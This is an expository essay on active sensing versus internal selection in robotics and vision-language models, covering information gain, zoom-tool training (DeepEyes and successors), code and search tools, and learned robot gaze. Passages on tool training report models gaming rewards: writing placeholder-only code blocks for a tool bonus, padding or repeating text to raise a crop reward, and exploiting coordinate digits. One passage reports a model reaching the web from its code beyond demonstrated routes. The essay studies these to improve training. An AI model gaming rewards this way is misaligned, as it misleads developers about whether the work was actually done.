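# Internal attention over stored inputs and active sensing that changes the world

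## Choosing among recorded data and acting to get new data

In robotics and computer vision, active sensing means choosing an action partly for the new evidence it should bring in from the environment, as when a drone drops lower to inspect a cracked roof tile. Internal selection means choosing which parts of already captured data to process. Examples include cropping a stored photograph and attention inside a neural network, which gives some parts of an input more weight than others. Cropping a photograph does not change the scene it shows, but a machine that moves around a room or handles objects in it may change the room.

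Suppose a warehouse robot must read the address label on a box and already has a photograph of the box. It could crop the photograph around the label and enlarge the crop, as some image models now learn to do. This collects no new data, so it helps only if the photograph already captured the letters. The robot could also zoom in and take another picture, which would show finer detail but a narrower view. If the label faces away, the robot could move its camera to the other side. If the label is on the underside, the robot could turn the box over, but that would also move the box and anything loose inside.

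### What counts as active perception

The idea is about as old as robot vision. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) traces it to Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, and to J. Martin Tenenbaum's 1970 thesis, in which a computer adjusted its own camera as part of recognising objects. In 1971 Barrow and Popplestone remarked that a vision system could resolve an ambiguity by walking round an object or, better still, prodding it. They offered no method for doing either, and the remark had little effect at the time.

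Research on active sensing began to develop as a subject in the late 1980s. In 1988, Ruzena Bajcsy described active sensing as a control problem in which the strategy for acquiring data depends on how the system currently interprets the data it has. The feedback she had in mind came from processed readings and was combined with prior knowledge of the scene, whereas a thermostat reacts to a raw reading. The same year, Yiannis Aloimonos and two co-authors described an active observer that controls the geometric parameters of its sensors to improve its perceptual results. Dana Ballard's "animate vision" of 1991 added that controlling gaze can simplify visual processing. For instance, a robot can fixate a point and use coordinates attached to it.

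In a retrospective, Bajcsy and colleagues define an active perceiver as an agent that "knows why it wishes to sense", then chooses what to perceive and decides how, when and where to perceive it. They use the mental terms loosely. The "why" means that the system's current state generates an expectation, which the sensing action tests. A control loop fixed in advance does not meet the definition, even if it moves the camera a lot.

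Their account does, however, include a good deal of internal selection. They list picking out the part of an image where a face outline may lie as a component of active perception, and they discuss attention at length as the means by which an agent chooses what to sense. By contrast, *Active Visual Perception*, a review by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025; journal version in *Sensors*, October 2026), defines perception as active when a system selects an action partly for its expected effect on later visual evidence and the resulting observation informs a later decision. This definition excludes attention within a fixed input, because such attention changes internal processing and brings in nothing from the environment. It also excludes a model that reasons over a single unchanging image and a camera on a predetermined track, although the same track would qualify if the system had chosen it to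 reveal a hidden region.

The older grouping makes sense if the concern is scarce computing power, since cropping an image and aiming a camera both reduce processing. The newer boundary is better for asking what a sensing system can do to its surroundings, but a further distinction is needed to separate zooming a lens from pushing a box aside. The newer boundary depends on the purpose of an action, so both count as active perception if they were done in order to see.

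### Where the action enters

The partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting under uncertainty, can be used to classify the choices a sensing system makes. Let s be the state of the world, a the action, s′ the next state and o the observation the sensor returns. The transition distribution, P(s′|s,a), gives the probability of each next state, and the observation model, P(o|s′,a), gives the probability of each sensor reading once the world is in state s′. Each choice can be classified by whether the action a affects the transition, the observation model, or neither.

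| Way of reading the label | Changes the box's transition | Changes the observation | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop the stored photograph | No | No | Internal selection |
| Zoom the lens | No | Yes | Pure sensing action |
| Drive the camera round | No, if it touches nothing | Yes | Pure sensing action |
| Turn the box over | Yes | Yes | Interactive probing |

The choice of crop, c, appears in neither distribution because the photograph, o, has already been taken. The system only computes some function g(o,c) of it. By a standard result in information theory, no function of o can carry more information about s than o does. A better crop can make the label on the box easier to read, but it can't show the underside, which the photograph didn't capture.

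A pilot experiment gives some idea of how much a fixed view can leave out. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Attention and its Intimate Links to Spatial Cognition*, asked eight people whether two objects built of plywood blocks were the same or different. The participants were right 37.8% of the time when they saw printed pictures with one view of each object, and 80.89% of the time when they could walk freely round the real objects. Each walking trial took about 25 views, 19.4 metres of walking and 53.3 seconds, compared with 23.6 seconds for the pictures. The comparison is rough because people had to answer "same" or "different", so guessing would have scored about 50%. A result well below that means the pictures misled people as well as giving them too little evidence. The gap therefore probably overstates the effect of the missing views alone.

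The last row of the table needs a qualification. If a fixed camera watches while the robot turns the box, the action affects the picture only through the new state s′, so once the box's new position is given, how it got there doesn't matter. Touch fits "both" more fully. A finger pressed into the cardboard dents it, and the force reading depends on the dent and also on how hard the finger pushed. In either case, the action affects the transition, which distinguishes interactive probing.

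A more serious difficulty is that whether an action counts as pure sensing depends on which variables the state includes. If s describes only the box, driving the camera around it is pure sensing. But if s also includes the camera's position, the same drive changes the state, and given the new state, the observation no longer depends on a. The same is true of zooming if s includes the lens setting.

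The cure is to split the state into e, the scene under observation, and x, the configuration of the sensor, and to put the question to e alone. A pure sensing action is then one for which

P(e′|e,x,a) = P(e′|e),

so that the scene goes on as it would have gone on anyway. The scene need not stand still. A box on a conveyor belt moves while the camera swings towards it, and the swing is still pure sensing so long as it makes no difference to the belt.

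Someone still has to decide which variables e includes. A camera on wheels casts a shadow, blocks an aisle and drains a battery that the next job needs. A worker who notices the lens turning towards her may step aside. Li and colleagues observe that moving the platform changes the observation and the physical state of the task at once. If e includes enough variables, almost no movement is pure sensing, so the pure sensing action is best treated as an idealisation. An action counts as pure sensing only relative to a list of variables that someone cares about, and they must choose that list before testing the action.

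### Two older versions of the distinction

In the 1990s, Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque drew a similar distinction in artificial intelligence when they added "knowledge-producing actions" to the situation calculus, a logical language for stating how actions change the facts of a world. Such an action, like reading a gauge, changes only what the system knows. Ordinary actions change other facts, and change the system's knowledge only as appropriate. Memory is a by-product of this scheme, because the system continues to know something until a relevant change occurs. In the notation above, a knowledge-producing action does not affect the scene's transition.

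Son and Baral (2001) illustrate the contrast using a high-security door. Pushing the door opens it if the lock is off and jams it if the lock is on. A robot that pushed the door to learn whether it was locked would find out, but might jam it. Many everyday actions also change the world and provide information, with less harm. Someone who flips a light switch and stays in the dark has changed the switch's position and learned that the bulb or the power has failed.

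Scherl and Levesque sorted actions by their effects, while the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio (1994) sorted them by purpose in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*. A pragmatic action brings someone physically closer to a goal. An epistemic action is a physical action whose main function is to improve thinking by reducing the memory it needs, the number of steps or the chance of error. Their evidence came from Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes made of four squares to fill complete rows.

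Players turned the shapes more often than placing them required. A shape with four orientations should need 1.5 turns on average if people decide first and move afterwards, but players used more. Some turned a shape before it was fully in view, which revealed its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds early. They did this more often when the visible part could belong to more than one shape. Later in the fall, players seem to have turned shapes instead of imagining them turned. A keypress can rotate a shape by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimate from pilot data on three players that imagining the same rotation takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. In about 1% of drops, players moved the shape to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count columns. They did this mostly when the drop was long.

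Kirsh and Maglio's proposed explanation suggests how a device for seeing might come to act. In their model, the attention process can trigger a rotation in the same way it triggers a look at another cell of the stored image, bypassing the process that decides where the shape should finally go. The process that selects among stored data can therefore also act to get new data. They argue that this is useful in Tetris because the rotate key always has the same local effect and there are no hidden states or other agents to interfere, conditions that aren't guaranteed in a warehouse.

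How far people play this way is in dispute. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, reported that players later undo a larger share of their moves as they improve. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, analysed 173 games by 59 players, from beginners to tournament winners, and found the reverse. They used five criteria to identify such moves. Under the two most lenient, the moves rose a little among weaker players and then declined, and experts did not rely on them under any of the five. They also reclassified the early turn as mainly pragmatic, arguing that thinking alone could not have revealed the hidden squares. Their version of the game shows each whole shape from the start, so their data cannot settle that case.

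Nobody in the exchange doubts that epistemic actions exist, but they are hard to identify. A Tetris player who moves a shape to the wall and back may be counting columns or may have changed her mind. Destefano and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to distinguish the two from a log of keypresses, although the log does record that the shape moved. An action can also have an epistemic purpose and still change the world, as when a player turns a shape in order to think and thereby alters the state of the game. Effects are a safer guide than purpose for judging what a sensing system may do to a scene, if only because an outsider can check them.

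### Information gain, and the word "agent"

Purpose does come back in, since an active system needs some measure of what an observation is worth. The usual one is information gain. Let b be the system's belief, a set of probabilities over the possible answers to a stated question, and let H(b) be its entropy, −Σ b(q) log₂ b(q), which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The information gain of an action is

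IG(a) = H(b) − E[H(b|o,a)],

where the expectation runs over the observations that the action might produce. In words, it is the amount by which the system expects its uncertainty to fall.

Suppose the label names one of four equally likely depots, so the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The label is equally likely to be on the far side of the box or on the underside. Driving round the box has a half chance of revealing the label and a half chance of leaving all 2 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 1 bit. Turning the box over to look underneath has the same odds and the same expected gain. The formula for information gain has no term for the condition of the box, so a system that maximised information gain alone would have no reason to prefer driving. Planners that score viewpoints for robot arms and drones often subtract a penalty for movement, but this penalty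 is not part of information gain, and somebody has to choose it.

When an action can change the thing being asked about, the stated question must also specify a time. Suppose a robot needs to find out where a box was meant to go, and the question is what is written on the box now. If the robot scrapes the label off, it will become certain that the answer is "nothing", and its entropy will drop to zero without it having learned the destination. Asking what was written on the box before the robot touched it avoids this problem.

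The measure also misses some of what looking achieves. An ideal reasoner that had already extracted all the information in the photograph would gain nothing by cropping it, or by turning a Tetris shape that is in full view. Real systems gain from these actions because their processing is limited. Kirsh and Maglio argue, against simple economic models of the value of information, that the value of an epistemic action depends on the computation in progress when it occurs.

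Robotics often uses "agent" for anything that senses and moves. Wheeler, in *Active Perception in Meaningful Worlds*, reserves "autonomous agent" for an integrated, self-controlling system that pursues goals over a long interaction with its environment and whose behaviour improves its chances of survival. His definition includes moths but not rivers, and he excludes plants by stipulation. Here, an agent is a system that chooses its actions by their consequences in pursuit of some goal, which is stricter than the first usage and looser than Wheeler's. Accounts of agency differ on what more the word should require. By this definition, a robot's sensing component, the part that decides what to look at or measure, comes close to being an agent once it compares possible views by the information each should yield. It may consider consequences only as far as the next photograph, or it may also consider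 what happens to the box.

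## Models that zoom into a stored image

A neural network can give the regions of a stored photograph different weights, which researchers call soft attention, or it can select one region and ignore the rest, which they call hard attention.

### Soft and hard attention

Soft attention gives every part of the input a weight and mixes the parts in proportion. Suppose a network has divided the photograph into patches and computed a list of numbers, vᵢ, to describe each one. It also computes a score rᵢ for how relevant each patch is to the question. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

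wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ),

and the network passes on the weighted sum Σ wᵢvᵢ. Three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No patch gets a weight of exactly zero, so the network still has to process the whole photograph. In return, a small change in a score makes a small change in the output. Training can therefore use ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps, each in the direction that reduces its error.

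Hard attention saves computation by processing only the regions it selects, but it is harder to train. The error signal can't pass back through the step that cuts out a patch, so the model can't learn where to place the patch by gradient descent alone. Mnih, Heess and colleagues got around this in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) by treating the choice of region as a control problem. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out choices and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

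Their network takes a series of glimpses. Each glimpse is a small sharp patch centred on a pair of coordinates, and it can include coarser patches that cover more of the surroundings. The network carries a summary of what it has seen from one glimpse to the next and uses the summary to choose the next pair of coordinates. After a fixed number of glimpses it names the object, and it receives a reward of 1 if the name is right and 0 otherwise. The training rule, known as REINFORCE, estimates how to change the network from M trial runs:

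(1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜⁱ | history) (Rₜⁱ − bₜ).

Here π is the probability the network assigned to its choice u at step t of run i, R is the reward that followed, and b is the reward the network predicted. The rule makes a choice more likely if it led to more reward than predicted and less likely if it led to less. It does not identify which glimpse in a successful run was the useful one.

On small images of handwritten digits, the error rate was 42.85% with one random glimpse and 1.29% with six. A simple network that saw the whole image at once did about as well, at 1.35%. The advantage of glimpses was clearer on larger images that also contained fragments of other digits, where the error rate was 10.83% with eight glimpses, compared with 16.51% for a small convolutional network that processed the whole image.

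Mnih and colleagues also separated looking from acting. At each step, their network outputs a glimpse location and a separate "environment action". With a still image the environment is fixed, so the only environment action is the answer. They also trained the network on a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. In the game, the environment action moves the paddle, while the glimpse location only selects which part of the current screen the network sees. They rewarded only catches and used that reward to train both outputs. The best network caught the ball about 85% of the time and learned to follow it with its glimpses.

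### How DeepEyes zooms

*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied hard selection to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters.

DeepEyes is given a question and an image, and writes out its reasoning. It then either answers or writes the coordinates of a rectangle (a bounding box). If it writes a box, ordinary software crops that rectangle from the original image and adds the crop to the conversation. The model continues from the whole conversation, including the original image, and can answer or zoom again, up to six times during training.

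Zheng and colleagues gave the model no worked examples of zooming. Their training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each question 16 times and compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the group. It then makes the better attempts more likely. The reward for an attempt τ is

R(τ) = R_acc(τ) + R_format(τ) + 𝟙[R_acc(τ) > 0] · R_tool(τ).

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second penalises badly formatted output. The third is a bonus for zooming at least once. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the model gets the bonus only if its answer is right.

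The choice of questions also helped. Zheng and colleagues dropped questions that the original model always or never got right. Among questions about fine detail, they kept only those the model could answer when given a crop of the correct region. The training set therefore favoured questions that the model was more likely to answer correctly if it zoomed in on the right region.

The model's behaviour changed in three stages over 80 training steps. During the first 20 steps it zoomed more and more often, but its boxes overlapped little with the regions that held the answer. From step 20 to step 45 it zoomed very often, wrote longer responses and became more accurate. From step 45 it zoomed and wrote less, while its boxes and answers stayed accurate. Zheng and colleagues take the last stage as a sign that the model narrows down the region internally and zooms to confirm. The bonus may also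 have contributed to the drop in zooming, since it rewards only the first zoom.

DeepEyes reached 90.1% accuracy on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in high-resolution photographs, such as the colour of an object or which of two things is further left. The model it started from reached 71.2%.

Zheng and colleagues call this zooming "active perception", although the image never changes. Li and colleagues' definition of active perception excludes such internal selection, but the older account by Bajcsy and colleagues could more easily include it.

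### How much of the gain comes from zooming

Most of the improvement on V* does not depend on the zoom. Zheng and colleagues also trained the same model on the same questions with text-only reasoning, and they varied the bonus. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V* and on HR-Bench, which has one set of images at 4K resolution and another at 8K.

| Training of the 7B model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
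|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Text-only reasoning | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Zooming, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Zooming, bonus whether right or wrong | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Zooming, bonus only when right | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

On V*, text-only training accounts for 17.3 of the 18.9 points gained, and the remaining 1.6 points amount to about three questions. On the 8K images, however, text-only training made the model worse and zooming made it better. Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. That alone can't explain its poor HR-Bench scores, since the text-only model never zoomed and did better on both sets.

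The starting score also depends heavily on the test set-up. In *DeepEyesV2*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported 78.5% on V* for the original model and 85.6% for DeepEyes, a gain of 7.1 points. In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, Helm and Gurevych (2026) measured 72.25% for the original model without a zoom tool and 15.71% with one. A model that hasn't learned to use the tool can do much worse with it, so giving both models the tool may overstate the trained model's advantage.

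Helm and Gurevych reached a similar conclusion about the source of the gains. Averaged over four benchmarks, training without any tool raised the original model's score from 57.6% to 72.6%, while the best earlier zooming model in their comparison reached 76.1%. About 15 points of the zooming model's gain therefore needed no zoom.

They also built a test that shows when zooming does help. Each image is a grid of photographs of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance, and the model must identify which one a given cell shows. Guessing would score 50%. On grids of 64 cells, a model they trained with a DeepEyes-style bonus scored 67.25% without the zoom tool and 88.5% with it. On grids of 256 cells, the scores were 56.25% and 75.25%. When a single photograph filled the image, access to the tool lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 79%. This fits the HR-Bench results, where zooming also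 helped most when the detail was small compared with the image.

### Getting a model to zoom in the right place

A model has to keep zooming long enough to become good at it. Helm and Gurevych conclude that models learn to zoom stably only if they first imitate demonstrations or receive a reward specific to the zoom tool. Early zooms are clumsy and lower the chance of a right answer, so a reward for accuracy alone teaches the model to stop zooming. Demonstrations don't always prevent this. Helm and Gurevych continued training one model for accuracy alone after it had learned from demonstrations. At first it used the tool in 60% to 90% of its attempts, but this rate began to fall about a third of the way through training and ended near zero. Another model, Mini-o3, went through the same two kinds of training and kept zooming.

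A model can also earn a bonus for tool use without using the tool to examine the image. Hong and colleagues tried to train a model, without demonstrations, to write image-processing code. When they rewarded only the result, the model stopped writing code. To encourage it to examine the image, they added a bonus for writing code, modelled on the one in DeepEyes. The model wrote working programs at first, but later it wrote exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

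Helm and Gurevych's own reward tries to measure whether the crop mattered. After a correct answer, their method takes a second crop from the wrong place. It then compares how probable the model's next passage of text is after the real crop, p, and after the wrong one, p′. The basic form of the reward is

log(2p / (p + p′)),

which is positive when the text fits the real crop better. As training goes on, the wrong crops overlap more with the real one and become harder to tell apart. The weakness is that the model writes the very text that measures its zoom. When Helm and Gurevych used only easy comparisons, the model raised its reward through the length of this text and by repeating its earlier wording. Two other base models could tell the crops apart by the digits of the box coordinates, without regard to the picture. The harder comparisons reduced the first problem, and a change in how the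 method built the wrong crop dealt with the second.

Even a model that zooms reliably may zoom in the wrong place. *Learning Where to Look* (2026), by researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and Alibaba, examines the wrong answers that a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave on V* before and after DeepEyes-style training. The researchers counted an observation error when the model had zoomed into a region without the key evidence, and a reasoning error when the crop held enough evidence but the model still answered wrongly. Observation errors made up about 74% of the original model's wrong answers and about 79% of the trained model's, though the samples are small, with about 23 and 19 wrong answers respectively. The same researchers later checked 50 unsuccessful attempts by three stronger models by hand and found that 41 failed because the model did not locate the evidence.

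They also measured how uncertain the model was about each token, the short unit of text it writes at each step. The entropy of its next-token probabilities averaged 0.522 for the tokens that make up a box, 0.229 for reasoning tokens and 0.006 for answer tokens. This entropy measures uncertainty about what to write, whereas the entropy used to define information gain measured uncertainty about the scene. Some uncertainty about a box is harmless, because a box a few pixels wider usually shows the same thing. High entropy is better read as a sign that other boxes are worth trying.

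Ordinary rewards are a poor guide to which crop the model should choose. Training makes a good crop less likely if the reasoning afterwards fails and the answer is wrong, and it makes a useless crop, such as an empty patch of sky, more likely if the model then guesses correctly. Models trained with REINFORCE in 2014 had the same problem.

To address this, the researchers propose Observation Policy Optimization, which gives the choice of box a separate reward. For each question, the model first makes two attempts. The method then finds the zooms where the choice of box had unusually high entropy and has the model continue again from the text just before them, for up to six more attempts. It rejects new boxes that overlap too much with those already tried. The remaining attempts share the same reasoning up to the zoom, so the method can compare their crops directly.

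A second vision-language model then judges each crop. Given the question, the correct answer and the crop, it labels the evidence in the crop insufficient, partial or sufficient, for a score of −1, 0 or 1. The method subtracts the average score of the competing crops from each score and divides by their standard deviation. If three crops each received a different label, their normalized scores would be about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If all three were sufficient, each would get 0 and the comparison would provide no training signal. The normalized score affects only the tokens that specify the crop. The rest of the text is trained on the outcome of the whole attempt, where a correct answer scores 0.8 without a zoom and 2.0 with one.

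The method raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 88.0% to 92.7% on V*, from 81.4% to 85.5% on HR-Bench 4K and from 76.5% to 80.8% on HR-Bench 8K. A fairer comparison is with DeepEyes-style training of the same model, using the same zoom tool and questions, which the method beat by 2.6, 3.1 and 3.0 points. Over the same baseline, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B gained 3.2, 6.9 and 5.3 points, while the older 7B model gained only 0.1 points on the 8K images. *Learning Where to Look* gives no error bars, and 2.6 points on V* is about five questions, but the improvement is fairly consistent across models and benchmarks. On the 2B model, V* accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.3% when the method picked at random which zooms to revisit, which suggests that the entropy signal contributes to the gains.

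The judge may limit how far this approach can go. If it calls a crop sufficient when it isn't, training will reinforce the mistake.

### What no crop can add

*Learning Where to Look* reports that ZwZ-8B, a model of similar size that uses no zoom tool, scores 91.1% on V* and 82.0% on HR-Bench 8K. Compared with the 8B model trained with Observation Policy Optimization, it scores slightly lower on V* and slightly higher on HR-Bench 8K. Its developers trained it with supervision about image regions so that it could answer in a single pass. A model trained this way can match one that zooms because the stored image already contains the evidence.

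The rule that no crop can carry more information about the scene than the stored image is known as the data-processing inequality, and it has a short proof. Let S be the scene, O the stored image, and Z everything that the model derives from the image, including all its crops, reasoning and answers. The mutual information I(S;O) is the amount, in bits, that the image reveals about the scene. Take the question and the trained model as given. Once O is fixed, Z depends only on how the model processes it and on random sampling, so the scene has no further influence on Z. The information that O and Z together carry about S can be split in two ways:

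I(S;O) + I(S;Z|O) = I(S;Z) + I(S;O|Z).

The second term on the left is zero, because Z adds nothing about the scene once O is known. The last term on the right can't be negative. It follows that

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;O).

Suppose again that a label names one of four equally likely depots, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. If the photograph is so blurred that it rules out only two of the depots, it supplies 1 bit. No amount of cropping, sharpening or reasoning can recover the second bit from the photograph. An enlarged crop may look clearer, but the software computed its extra pixels from the original ones.

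The limit applies to the stored file, which may hold more than the network first receives. Many systems shrink a large image before processing it. If a photograph is 8,000 pixels wide and a letter on the label is 16 pixels wide, shrinking the photograph to 1,000 pixels makes the letter 2 pixels wide. A crop from the full-size file gives the network all 16. Helm and Gurevych describe another model, VisionThink, that starts from a reduced image and can request the original. In such cases, zooming gives the network new information, but all of it was already in the file.

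Poor training may produce wasted zooms, empty code or wrong answers, but the model can't improve its score by rearranging the scene, because cropping an image doesn't move anything in the scene. The model's answer may still affect the world if somebody acts on it. But during training on stored images, the correct answers are fixed in advance, so such effects don't improve its score.

### From cropping to code and web search

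These limits depend on what the tool can do, and the interface between model and tool is easy to extend. The model writes a request in an agreed format, a separate program carries it out, and the result is added to the conversation. In DeepEyes, the program takes the coordinates of a box and returns a crop, so the worst outcome is a useless crop or an error. Zheng and colleagues added a second tool, which rotates the image, by describing it in the model's instructions. Accuracy on a set of rotated images of text rose from 80.1% to 83.6% without retraining.

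In *Thyme*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own Python programs to crop and rotate images, adjust contrast and do calculations. The data-processing inequality still applies to any picture that such a program computes from the stored image. But unlike the box coordinates used by DeepEyes's crop tool, a general-purpose program can also change or delete files on the computer that runs it. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the code in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the rest of the system. The sandbox scans each program, blocks it if it contains operations such as deleting, moving or renaming files, and stops any program that runs for more than 10 seconds.

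The sandbox also corrects small mistakes in the model's code, such as bad indentation and crop boxes that extend beyond the image. It keeps variables from one program to the next, so an earlier program can affect a later one. These features make the code more likely to work, but the program that runs may differ from the one the model wrote.

Web search also removes the limit on information, because web pages can supply facts that no crop of the stored image contains. The model that Hong and colleagues built can run Python, send text queries to a search engine, and submit the whole original image to an outside service that returns five web pages with visually similar images. For example, to identify a flower, it can crop the picture to examine the petals and then search for the species. On MMSearch, a benchmark of questions that call for a search, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 12.8% without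 search and 52.2% with it. Hong and colleagues' trained model scored 63.7%.

| What the model writes | What comes back | What the request can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinates of a box | Part of the stored image | Nothing outside the conversation | Zheng and colleagues |
| A Python program | Processed images, numbers or errors | Files and settings, unless the sandbox prevents it | Zhang and colleagues |
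| A program or a search query | Also web pages and search results | Also what outside services receive and record | Hong and colleagues |

A search chosen for the evidence it may bring is active sensing, even though no camera moves. It is also pure sensing if it changes none of the variables that someone cares about. Searching for a flower does not change the flower, but uploading the photograph does change the state if one of those variables is who holds a copy. This may matter a good deal if the photograph shows a person or a confidential document.

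Training can also lead a model to use a tool in ways its developers never demonstrated. Hong and colleagues first trained their model on worked examples from larger models, then rewarded it only for accuracy and correct format. They report that during this second stage it began to open web pages from within its Python code, which none of the worked examples had done. They show only one case, so it is unclear how common this was. The model already had a search tool, and opening a page for more evidence is a sensible way to answer a question. The reward reinforced this behaviour whenever it led to more right answers. Whether such a search makes the model an agent is a separate question, but a developer who wants to isolate the model has to consider everything its code can reach, including routes that the examples never used.

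## Robot cameras that learn where to point

A robot that needs to read a label outside its current photograph has to point its camera somewhere else, because cropping the photograph can't reveal the label. Some robots use a hand-written planner that scores possible views, while others learn where to point. In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) trained a movable camera to find objects without giving it examples of where to look.

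### An eye rewarded through the hand

EyeRobot is a robot with one arm and one camera. The camera sits at the base of the arm on a gimbal, a motorised mount that turns it left, right, up and down. The lens covers 110 degrees, but the arm works over an arc of about 210 degrees, so much of the workspace is always out of view.

Two neural networks run the robot. The hand network moves the arm. It learns by behaviour cloning, which means copying demonstrations, in this case recordings of people steering the arm by remote control. At each step it takes the current camera view and predicts the arm's movements over the next second. The eye network turns the camera in one of eight directions or keeps it still. It learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward depends on how closely the hand network's prediction matches the demonstration:

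r = −d(p̂, p).

Here p is the path the gripper took in the demonstration, p̂ is the path the hand network predicted, and d is the Fréchet distance between them, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. If the camera points at a bare stretch of table, the image doesn't show where the towel is, and the hand network will probably get the path wrong. The prediction improves when the towel is in view, so the eye network receives a higher reward.

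The hand network learns from the views the eye network supplies, so it learns poorly when those views are poor. Kerr and colleagues therefore first pretrained the eye network on still frames. In this stage, the reward was 0 when a chosen object was out of view and rose to 1 as the object reached the centre of the picture.

Both networks receive each camera image as four crops around the same central point, from wide to narrow, all with the same pixel dimensions. This is internal selection by a fixed rule. It makes the centre of the picture the sharpest part, so pointing the camera straight at an object becomes more useful. When Kerr and colleagues used a single image of even resolution instead, the camera kept its target only loosely in view. In a task that required the gripper to hover over an emergency-stop button, the gripper's average error rose from 4.4 to 6.4 centimetres.

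### Searching, switching and tracking

Of the five tasks, the hardest for visual search required the robot to pick up a towel and drop it in a bucket, either or both of which might start out of view. The trained camera swept back and forth until the towel appeared, stayed on it during the grasp, and then turned to look for the bucket. In another task, an experimenter moved a shelf while the arm was carrying an eraser to it, and the camera followed the shelf independently of the arm. In tasks where people moved the target, the camera also learned to watch for early cues, such as a person putting the object down.

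Nobody demonstrated how to search, but the pretraining directly rewarded finding objects. Kerr and colleagues therefore trained a second version for the towel task without pretraining, and it still learned to search over long distances. Both versions scored 60% when neither object was in view at the start. With only the towel in view, the pretrained version scored 95% and the other 40%. With only the bucket in view, the pretrained version scored 50% and the other 70%. Each arrangement had only ten trials. The reported averages were 72.2% with pretraining and 62.1% without, with margins of roughly 13 and 14 points. Both averages are about a point higher than the plain means of the four arrangements. The searching therefore seems to have come from the task reward, but the benefit of pretraining is less certain.

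Kerr and colleagues also used the same demonstrations to train versions with conventional cameras. One used a fixed camera overlooking the whole workspace, one used a camera on the robot's wrist, and one used both.

| Test | Movable eye | Fixed camera | Wrist camera | Wrist and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the eraser on the shelf | 60% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Same, but the shelf moves after the grasp | 100% | Not reported | 10% | 40% |
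| Hover over the button, small moves | 4.0 cm error | 7.8 cm | 5.3 cm | 7.1 cm |
| Hover over the button, large moves | 4.7 cm error | 9.9 cm | 4.7 cm | 5.5 cm |

The wrist camera did best when it could see the eraser from the start. It did badly when the shelf moved, because it moves with the arm and can't search independently. The fixed camera's picture was too coarse for the robot to grasp the eraser. The movable eye's clearest advantage was finding objects that had left its view.

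### Practising inside a recording

A demonstration happens only once, but the eye network has to try many directions. Kerr and colleagues therefore replaced the movable eye with a 360-degree video camera while people steered the arm. The camera records every direction at once, so software can later cut out what the eye would have seen in any of them. Each practice run starts at a random moment in a demonstration, with the simulated eye pointing in a random direction. The video freezes for 30 steps while the eye searches, then plays for 100 more.

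The eye network therefore does internal selection during training and active sensing on the robot, with the same outputs in both cases. The condition for a pure sensing action holds exactly in training, because the next frame already exists whatever the eye does. The hand network can't change the video either. If it predicts a bad grasp, the recorded arm still picks up the towel.

Reinforcement learning credits a turn of the camera with later rewards, but the eye network trained on recordings, so it could not increase its reward by disturbing the scene. The same is true of training on stored photographs. Recordings can therefore also serve as a safeguard, but they gave the network no chance to learn what disturbances its choices might cause.

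On the robot, the camera's choices affect the scene because the view determines what the arm does, whereas a wrong guess in the recording lowers the reward without changing the video. Kerr and colleagues describe a failure they call blind grasping, in which the robot sometimes looks left, sees no towel, and grasps at an average position on the right without looking there. The gripper then closes on whatever is there. Kerr and colleagues attribute the failure to the demonstrations, few of which had objects near the edges of the workspace.

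The recording also differs from the robot in simpler ways. The simulated eye has no inertia, so Kerr and colleagues gave the real one two seconds instead of one to search before the arm moved. Because the 360-degree camera filmed from a single point, during training the eye could turn but not move sideways to see round an obstacle. They consider this the system's main limitation.

### Gaze learned from people and from labels

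Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision in Action*, used human demonstrations to teach a robot where to look. The robot has two arms for handling objects and a third that serves as a neck, with an iPhone on the end as its camera. The neck can shift the camera as well as turn it, so the robot can look round a shelf or down into a bag. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moves the neck by moving her head, and sees only what the robot's head camera has captured. A network then learns to copy the neck and arm movements together.

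Xiong and colleagues tested the robot on three tasks: taking an object out of a bag (10 trials), moving a cup from a shelf to a hidden saucer (20 trials), and putting a lime in a pot and the pot on a trivet (20 trials). The robot's average success rate was 45 percentage points higher with the moving head camera alone than with a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras. Adding the wrist cameras to the head camera lowered the success rate by about 18 points.

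The comparison used the same demonstrations for every set of cameras, but it still favoured the head camera because the operators had looked through it during each demonstration. That camera therefore always showed enough to do the task, but nobody had ensured that the chest and wrist cameras did. Copying also passes on the operators' habits, such as their search order in the cup task, where they always searched the lower shelf first and then the upper one if necessary.

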